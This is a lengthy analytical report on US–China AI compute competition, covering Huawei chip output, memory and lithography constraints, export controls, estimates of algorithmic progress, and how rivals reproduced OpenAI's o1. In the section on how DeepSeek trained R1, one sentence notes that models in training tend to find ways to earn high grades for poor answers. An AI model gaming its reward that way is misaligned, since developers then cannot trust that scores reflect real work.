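Domestic production is the source of China's chips that the US can least easily cut off, and Huawei dominates it. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Huawei behind in both the number of chips it produces and the performance of each chip.

| 2026 production | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
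| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. American supply also includes chips that Nvidia doesn't make. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about two million H100e of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice Huawei's output for the year.

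Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is rated at about half an H100. The older 910C is rated at about 0.8, partly because it has larger processors, many of them from TSMC. Huawei made the 950's processors smaller, probably because the Chinese foundry SMIC would have produced too many faulty large ones. In Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei will make 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs this year:

1.07 million × 0.5 + 0.43 million × 0.8 ≈ 0.88 million H100e.

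The 910Cs, which use leftover and smuggled foreign memory, supply almost 40 percent of the compute. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM.

The gap is smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the 950 costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At these prices, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950 and the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

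### Memory first, chip performance later

When a model generates text, the chip running it reads the model's weights over and over. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes this fast by stacking memory beside the processor. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, only recently began producing HBM in quantity, so Huawei has given half of this year's chips a slower type of memory. This limits them mainly to processing the user's input, the first stage of answering a request.

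Epoch AI separated the effects of memory and chip performance by asking what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The production gap is then

Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM × its advantage in compute per gigabyte.

The gap is 73 × 2.7, or almost 200, in 2026 and 11 × 9, or about 100, in 2028. Memory, the first factor, causes most of the gap in 2026, but SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. The second factor grows because Nvidia's newer chips get more calculations out of each gigabyte.

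With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make around one million H100e in 2028, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The 2026 figure of 4 percent is not directly comparable because it includes stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. On a like-for-like basis, Nvidia's advantage halves in two years. Smuggling could help Huawei, but not enough to catch up. If Huawei obtained ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would make only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

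Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that China could make 12 million to 18 million H100e in 2030. Epoch AI calls this a rough scenario. The total is 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, and Nvidia's output will probably have grown further by 2030.

Even with more memory, Chinese chips would still have weaker processors. SMIC fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin chips. The US restricts sales of the lithography machines that print finer patterns, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own such machines before 2030. Nvidia launched the B200 in late 2024, and Huawei plans to match it in late 2028, which would leave Huawei's chips about four years behind.

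Huawei can put more silicon into each chip, but the share of usable chips falls steeply with size. If faults occur evenly across a wafer, the yield (the share of processors that work) for area A is

Y = e^(−DA),

where D is the density of faults. Suppose that 70 percent of phone processors of 137 square millimeters work. At the same density, only 12 percent of AI processors of 800 square millimeters would work. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on another, which requires both to work. About half of the stacked phone processors would pass, but fewer than 2 percent of the large AI ones. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and plans no stacked AI chip until 2030. Nvidia expects to ship one in 2028, on a more advanced process.

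Huawei is most competitive at connecting many weak chips. Its next system links 8,192 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But all 72 Nvidia chips can communicate at full speed at once, while traffic between Huawei's chips passes through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows the system.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

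The Horinger site is an example of the shortage. In August 2026 it had about 81,000 H100e, 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

Horinger is two years behind the record, since the world's largest AI data center had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. At that rate, a ratio of 14 to one is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months. The comparison covers only data centers that Epoch AI can observe, and Chinese developers may have larger ones that use smuggled or rented Nvidia chips.

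A two-year gap in data center size is much longer than the seven-month lag in models. Chinese developers could be making up the difference by using better methods or distillation, renting chips abroad, or devoting more of their compute to leading models.

### How a chip lead ages

A chip lead ages faster the more computing power the world adds. The amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which means that it doubles about every nine months. When additions grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. After two years it would be

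2.5² ≈ 6.3

times as large, so today's chips would make up only 16 percent of it.

Growth may slow. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, though they are not statistically significant. Suppose that additions stopped growing altogether and stayed at their present level. Each year would then add about ln 2.5, or 0.92, times today's stock. After two years today's chips would make up

1 / (1 + 2 × 0.92) ≈ 35 percent.

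Neither figure accounts for chips wearing out. Epoch AI estimates that chips typically last three to six years, so the true shares would be somewhat lower.

A single leak of chips therefore matters less over time. The 660,000 smuggled H100e were about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and would be about half a percent two years later. By then, a steady flow of smuggled chips or rented capacity would matter far more.

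The same arithmetic applies to the leader. The US has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If it stopped adding chips while China's stock grew 2.5-fold per year, China would catch up in

log 7.2 / log 2.5 ≈ 2.2 years.

Neither condition holds now. Huawei's output grew from about 530,000 H100e in 2025 to an estimated 880,000 in 2026. That is a factor of about 1.7, well below the world's growth rate. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters of 2026. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the latest increase went mainly to memory, the component that Huawei most lacks.

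### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics of export controls argue that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, made this case for years. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that American officials approved the H200 partly because they hoped to slow China's push for independence in chips.

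There is good evidence that the controls raised demand for Chinese chips. Cambricon's revenue grew more than fivefold in 2025, the year the US restricted the H20. One customer, probably ByteDance, provided 79 percent of its revenue in 2024, but Cambricon gained four large new buyers in 2025. Its average price also rose by about a quarter, though the end of an early discount may explain some of the increase. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI compute in the same period.

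Having more customers can also improve a chipmaker's software. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, improved over years as leading developers ran into faults and Nvidia fixed them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's equivalent, CANN, could improve in the same way now that Chinese developers have fewer alternatives.

However, more demand increases production only if factories can make more chips, and Huawei's output is limited by memory and lithography equipment, which US export controls also cover. A ban on selling finished chips to China gives Huawei more customers, while restrictions on memory and equipment limit how many of them it can serve. Epoch AI's projections imply that the supply limits will outweigh the added demand until at least 2030. Over a longer period, the added demand could matter more, since a larger market gives Chinese firms more money and practice for developing their own equipment.

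Beijing's handling of the H200 also weakens the case for selling more chips. China held back imports after the US had approved them, so its chipmakers would have had some protection even without American controls, though Beijing might not have held them back if the US had never restricted sales.

Claims that China has already overcome the controls are doubtful. A Huawei executive said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely done so, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. But DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. A recent study also found numerical patterns in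 leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed China to buy.

### Rated compute and usable compute

An H100e measures a chip's peak performance, but software determines how much of that performance a developer gets. On one type of Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, so China's share of usable computing power is probably smaller than its share measured in H100e.

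Counts in H100e can also understate how useful a chip is for running models. The H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users because of its memory bandwidth. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be about 3 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1 percent.

The counts also omit hidden chips and include some that are broken or not yet installed. Sellers record revenue when they deliver to a server assembler, and weeks or months can pass before the chips run in a data center. As a rough check on the total, a Chinese government speech put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it is about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted inside China.

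National totals are an even poorer guide to how much compute goes into developing new models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading American developers used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a third of the world's stock. OpenAI used 1.74 million. It used about half of its compute that year for research and training and the rest to serve users, which would leave around 870,000 H100e for development.

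No comparable estimate exists for Chinese developers, but an upper limit can be calculated. If China's six leading AI companies shared all 2.8 million H100e equally, each would have about 470,000, or 27 percent of OpenAI's total. They have fewer in practice because many other users need those chips. Differences in revenue and spending are likely to widen the gap. The six companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

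## Statistical estimates of what compute and know-how contribute

The US has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, but its best models are only about seven months ahead. How much a sevenfold advantage helps depends on how strongly performance responds to compute and how far better methods can make up for less compute. Researchers estimate both by comparing models that differ in training compute, release date and developer.

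### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They calculated its training compute as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training data. Then they fitted the equation

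ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β_0 + β_c log(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i.

Here y_i is model i's score, corrected for guessing, so the left side is the logarithm of its odds of answering correctly. The constant β_0 sets the starting level. The other terms divide the differences between models into four parts:

- β_c log(c_i) is the effect of scale, where c_i is training compute.
- δ_t is the same for every model released in period t, and so captures progress that all developers share.
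- ν_j is the same for every model from developer j, and so captures technology specific to that developer, its "secret sauce".
- ε_i is whatever remains, such as a model's specialization or luck in training.

The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. An American model with seven times the training compute of an otherwise identical Chinese model would score about 66 percent where the Chinese model scored 50 percent.

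The other effects can be converted into compute. A period effect δ_t is worth as much as multiplying compute by

M = 10^(δ_t / β_c).

A developer in early 2023 would have needed 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5, times as much compute to get the same score as one in the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025. That is slightly more than the American advantage in compute, so a country with a seventh of the leader's compute could use late-2024 methods to match the leader's results from early 2023.

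By the same conversion, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Nvidia about 61 times as efficiently. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release period, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Compute explains 32 percent of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45 percent among models from ten major developers. Developer effects explain 14 to 34 percent, depending on the sample, and shared progress explains 3 to 10 percent. The remaining 32 to 47 percent is specific to individual models. These shares come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each improves the fit.

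The paper's best-known result, that scale accounts for 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier, comes from a different calculation, which covers only the highest-scoring models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. The table breaks down the improvement from one to the other, and does the same for the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15 percent.

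| Change in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15 percent: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Training compute rose 5,000-fold between the two best models and fell 50-fold between the two small ones. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a country is unlikely to stay dominant unless it has more compute than its rivals, and that better methods mainly reduce the compute needed to repeat what larger models could already do.

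### How firm the 80 to 90 percent is

Llama 2 is a low starting point for a study of the frontier, because GPT-4, a more capable model, had come out four months earlier. The 5,000-fold increase therefore runs from a mid-sized open-weight model to one of the largest models anyone had trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also puts growth in compute for the largest training runs at fivefold a year. At that rate, compute would have risen only 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

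Some of the compute figures are also doubtful. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's size, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside website's estimate. When they left such estimates out, DeepSeek V3 became the top model and compute still contributed the most. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 operations, about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 for a later version of V3. This is probably because their formula counts all 671 billion of V3's parameters, while V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some parameters for each token (37 billion in V3). With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would explain about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds difference between Llama 2 and V3, instead of 1.5.

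If GPT-4.5 is also a mixture of experts, its compute estimate would be too high for the same reason. That could explain its large negative model-specific effect, since overestimating compute makes a model look inefficient. GPT-4.5 may also have actually been inefficient. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that many people found it disappointing.

Compute also has a weaker effect among large models. In the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times the compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79. At that rate, compute would explain about two-thirds of the gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds. Shared progress would explain another 0.8.

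The main result depends on one benchmark, but a second gives similar results. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems, compute accounts for 73 to 75 percent of the best models' performance, and shared progress contributes a factor of 11.

Leaving out reasoning models is more serious, because they have since become standard at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues excluded them because the data do not show how much compute they use while answering. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times the training compute to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on a set of science questions. Across several tests and models, the gain was equivalent to around ten times the training compute, although the extra training probably increased compute use by less than 20 percent. Part of the gain came from letting the models think for longer. Reasoning models were a large improvement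 in know-how that rivals soon reproduced. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them to the analysis, the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress fell, though scale remained the largest factor.

Growth rates offer a rough check. If training compute grows fivefold per year and methods improve threefold, the share of compute in the growth of effective compute is

log 5 / (log 5 + log 3) ≈ 59 percent.

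Compute was therefore probably the largest source of progress at the frontier, but a share of half to two-thirds is easier to defend than 80 or 90 percent.

### What a developer effect contains

The developer effects do not show that American companies have better methods than Chinese ones. OpenAI's effect is equivalent to about ten times the compute of a small developer, and Anthropic's to about nine. The figure is seven for Alibaba's Qwen group and 23 for 01.AI, another Chinese developer. Many of these estimates are also very imprecise. OpenAI's 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 550.

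Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest effects in the regression, and both trained small models with the help of larger ones. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the original's outputs. The regression counts only the small model's compute, so some of what looks like know-how is compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example of this kind of training, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute.

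Even a precise developer effect could not show how quickly a secret leaks, because ν_j has no date. It is an average over the whole period. Suppose one developer starts out ten times as efficient as its rivals, but its methods leak and it has no advantage in the second half. Another developer is 3.2 times as efficient throughout. If each releases the same number of models in both halves, the regression gives them the same effect, since

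½ log 10 + ½ log 1 = log 3.2.

The leak would also make the rivals more efficient. The regression would count this gain as shared progress, whether the rivals got the methods from the leak, discovered them themselves or read them in a paper.

To measure erosion, researchers would have to estimate a separate effect for each developer in each period, ν_jt, and see how fast the differences between developers shrink. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer to do this. The period effects also do not show methods spreading steadily, since the whole 7.5-fold gain appears between the first and second periods, with no further gain in the third. Among major developers alone, the gain is only about twofold and not statistically significant.

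### Methods that are worth more with more compute

The regression assumes that a better method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this was not true of the most important methods of the past decade. The paper sought to explain an earlier estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which implied that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

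The researchers first removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, they reduced it by a factor of only 7.9, even including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, the older design it replaced.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted the avoidable part with the formula

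L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is training compute and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the avoidable loss by 19 percent for a transformer, but by only 14 percent for an LSTM. If the two losses are set equal, the amount of LSTM compute that each unit of transformer compute replaces grows in proportion to

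C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39.

The switch is thus worth about 2.4 times as much to a developer with ten times the compute.

Suppose two countries train LSTMs and the leader has seven times the follower's compute. Someone then publishes the transformer, and both countries adopt it. If the transformer makes the follower's compute worth ten times as much, it makes the leader's worth 10 × 7^0.39, or about 21 times as much, because the gain grows with compute. Measured in LSTM compute, the leader's advantage grows from sevenfold to about 15-fold, even though the follower also has the complete method.

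The second scale-dependent improvement was a better split of compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 paper had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, but in 2022 another group showed that training data should grow just as fast as the model. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small training runs but much more in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for training runs at 2023 scale, the switch to the transformer brought a 352-fold gain, this correction 3.7-fold, and the other improvements 2.6-fold. Together these make a 3,360-fold gain. The transformer and this correction, whose effects depend on the size of the training run, account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. In small runs, the whole decade's progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain.

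These totals extrapolate from experiments that used at most about 10^18 operations to the 2023 scale of about 10^22. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total could range from 485 to almost 36,000, even with the curves fixed to a measured result. In each variant, most of the gain still comes from the two scale-dependent changes. The evidence that methods can favor whoever has more compute is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the effect.

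Such methods also seem to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements from after 2017 and found that they raised the transformer's exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change between 2022 and 2025 in how responsive scores were to compute. Most published methods probably help a leader and a follower by similar factors, while an occasional major one widens the gap.

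### How much compute a follower needs for its own research

A follower short of compute could still invent methods itself. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, examined how much compute this takes. He listed 36 innovations behind the main training runs of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the computing operations in the original paper's experiments and the capacity of the hardware used.

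Many of the innovations needed very little compute. Developing the transformer took one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. He concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries in improving their methods.

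Other innovations needed few operations but many chips. One way of splitting a model across machines required hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s, because nobody could test it on fewer. Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the number of operations required grew about 2.5-fold per year, and the hardware capacity required grew about twofold. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. The Chinese data center at Horinger already has about 80 times that capacity.

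The catalog also includes such work by Chinese companies. Six of the 36 innovations came from China and 24 wholly or partly from the US, although the Chinese number is probably inflated because DeepSeek tends to cite its own research. DeepSeek's experiments for one innovation, multi-head latent attention, used about 4,000 times as many operations as those in the transformer paper.

However, Barnett could count only the experiments that researchers reported. The count omits failed attempts, most later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed developers kept secret. The missing tests matter because small experiments can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A method can also look bad at small scale but work well at large scale, so a follower with few chips might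 wrongly reject it.

China therefore has enough compute to invent methods, but its leading companies have far fewer chips than OpenAI and can test fewer methods at the scale of a leading model.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. The halving time of about eight months given earlier matches the estimate by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models and considered only initial training. Their formula treats better methods as equivalent to extra data or a larger model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a similar rate from the falling prices of open-weight models, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware.

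*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many benchmarks into one capability score. It used models of different sizes from the same family to estimate how much compute alone adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to algorithmic progress.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier result falls. For each of several scores on a combined index, it fitted a line to the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them. The estimated reductions ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold per year, with a median of 16-fold and an average, weighted by the author's judgment, of almost 60-fold.

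| Source | What it measures | Yearly reduction in compute or cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of using open-weight models | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability beyond what compute explains | About 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
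| MIRI | Cheapest way to repeat an old result, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |

The last range is the MIRI author's forecast for the following year, with 20-fold as the central guess. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with a range of twofold to 50-fold, including training after the main run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

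All these estimates have weaknesses. The formula of Ho and colleagues assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the formula may fail to separate their effects. Epoch AI reports a calculation by the researcher Parker Whitfill in which progress is up to nine times slower. Readers of MIRI's post objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more when they answer. One reader suspected that two unusually inefficient models had inflated the result. Without them, the average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

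The estimated contribution of new methods also depends on the performance level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that if the level is easy to reach, old methods can reach it with a little more compute, so new methods look unimportant. If it is hard, old methods might need an unlimited amount of compute, and new methods seem to explain nearly everything.

Much of the progress may come from data instead of model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and attributed most of the gain to the data. The newer datasets were much larger, and their makers had trained programs to select the most useful text. Beren Millidge reached the same conclusion in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) but saw signs that new designs have started to matter more. Gundlach and colleagues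 are less sure about data, because most older web datasets differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three. If data matter most, a follower could gain some of the progress by downloading public datasets, but a leader could keep the rest private.

Matching an old result is easier than pushing the frontier because the follower knows that the result is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leading model's outputs. Suppose a leader uses 10,000 chips to reach a new level of capability. A year later, a follower taking the same amount of time would need about 3,300 chips if the compute required falls threefold a year, 1,700 if it falls sixfold, 625 if it falls 16-fold and 170 if it falls 60-fold. At the 16-fold rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the result in about eight months.

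The leader cannot assume that its own next model will improve at the same rate. Training on a stronger model's outputs makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Its rate of progress is also harder to measure, because measuring it requires knowing how well old methods would work with today's compute, and nobody spends a frontier budget testing outdated methods. The 16- to 60-fold estimates therefore describe how quickly a leader stops being the only one with an old capability. The three- to sixfold estimates are a better guide to how much its own methods add at the frontier.

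## Methods that rivals reproduced, and how long it took

Histories of individual methods can show how fast each one spread, which the statistical estimates cannot. Reasoning models have the best-documented history, and they brought a gain equivalent to increasing training compute around tenfold. OpenAI announced the first one, o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with similar scores, on 20 January 2025, just over four months later.

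### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

Language models often do better on hard problems if they first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make its o1 model good at this. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. o1's scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. On the AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on average, while the older GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

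Rivals therefore knew roughly what the approach was, that it worked, and that more compute would improve the results further. OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the practice problems, how it rewarded good reasoning or the size of the model. It published a few of o1's chains of thought as samples but showed users only summaries, for reasons that included "competitive advantage". Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* explains that a limited number of examples is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner, so rivals could have used o1's full chains of thought as training data.

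### How other developers followed

The main puzzle for outsiders was how to reward reasoning. A developer could train a second model to grade every step, or have the model explore a tree of possible next steps and keep the best branches. *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes four attempts at constructing long chains of thought, made by 8 October. The main attempt combined step-by-step grading with reasoning trees. By 22 November, according to the paper's second part, the team had switched to training on o1's own outputs, which worked better but taught them less about the method.

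Companies that already had reinforcement learning teams moved faster. DeepSeek previewed a smaller reasoning model in November 2024, and Alibaba released one the same month. Google followed in December and Anthropic in February 2025.

These release dates are a poor guide to how long each company needed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1. If that is true, Anthropic had the method about five months before it released a reasoning model. OpenAI had probably also finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than the release dates imply.

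### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek published both the model and an account of its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler method than many outsiders had been trying. The team took DeepSeek-V3 after its initial training and gave it problems with answers that a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded those with the right final number or code that passed its tests. The program also rewarded putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

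The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i is its advantage. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far the model can change in one step.

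This was enough to raise the model's AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The model began to write longer chains of thought and check its own work without being given examples of either. DeepSeek avoided using a second model to grade reasoning, because models in training tend to find ways to get high grades for poor answers.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore started again from V3, trained it on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning examples and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then trained V3 on all of them and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The finished R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME and 71.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 79.2 and 75.7 percent for the December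 2024 version of o1.

R1 shows that a simple method can produce a model close to o1, but not that OpenAI used the same method.

### What was already public

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek also used GRPO for V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

In the early *DeepSeekMath* experiments, GRPO modestly raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems, from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. Its main attraction was that it used less memory than PPO, the older standard method. PPO needs a second model of similar size to predict how much reward an unfinished answer will earn, whereas GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem. When Guo and colleagues tuned PPO carefully, it did nearly as well as GRPO.

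The main change by January 2025 was the model that DeepSeek started from. If all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens to a weak model on most hard problems. Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty was in building a good, cheap base model such as V3. DeepSeek had spent 2024 building one, and o1's announcement did little to shorten that work.

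The timing of R1's release shows how quickly a well-prepared follower could act on the news about o1. A developer without a model like V3 would have needed much longer, even with DeepSeek's method.

### The compute behind o1 and R1

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25. The estimate for R1 is fairly firm because DeepSeek disclosed V3's active parameters and training data. Its initial training took

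6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations,

and reinforcement learning added a smaller amount. The estimate for o1 is speculative. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training cost little by comparison.

If both estimates are right, DeepSeek used a tenth of the compute. Part of the difference comes from timing, since V3 appeared seven months after GPT-4o. If methods improve three- to sixfold per year, seven months of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of two or three. The rest could come from better methods at DeepSeek, R1's slightly weaker results, or an error in the estimate for o1. Some people at OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

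The reasoning training was cheap once V3 existed. A longer version of the R1 paper lists 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. These figures exclude the earlier experiments with a smaller model.

Epoch AI had estimated a training cost of about $1 million from the first version of DeepSeek's paper, which left out several settings. It had to infer the number of answers used in each training step from DeepSeek's earlier work, and assumed 65,536 when the real number was 512. The cost estimate was only about three times too high because other assumptions erred in the opposite direction. A follower working from the first version would have had to find such settings by trial and error, even though DeepSeek had published the algorithm and the model's weights.

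### AlphaFold 2

An earlier case involved a small academic team with far less computing power. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes with unprecedented accuracy in CASP14, a public competition. According to Epoch AI, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. The program compared the sequences of related proteins, used attention (the mechanism at the heart of the transformer) and produced a three-dimensional structure directly. DeepMind had not yet published the detailed architecture, the measure of error used in training or several training techniques.

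The academics built RoseTTAFold within seven months. It scored about 80 out of 100 on the competition's proteins, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, so RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from a perfect match. RoseTTAFold may have used only half as much compute, roughly 1.4 × 10^21 operations against 3 × 10^21, which could explain some of the shortfall. Epoch AI suspects that AlphaFold 2 also had the more efficient method.

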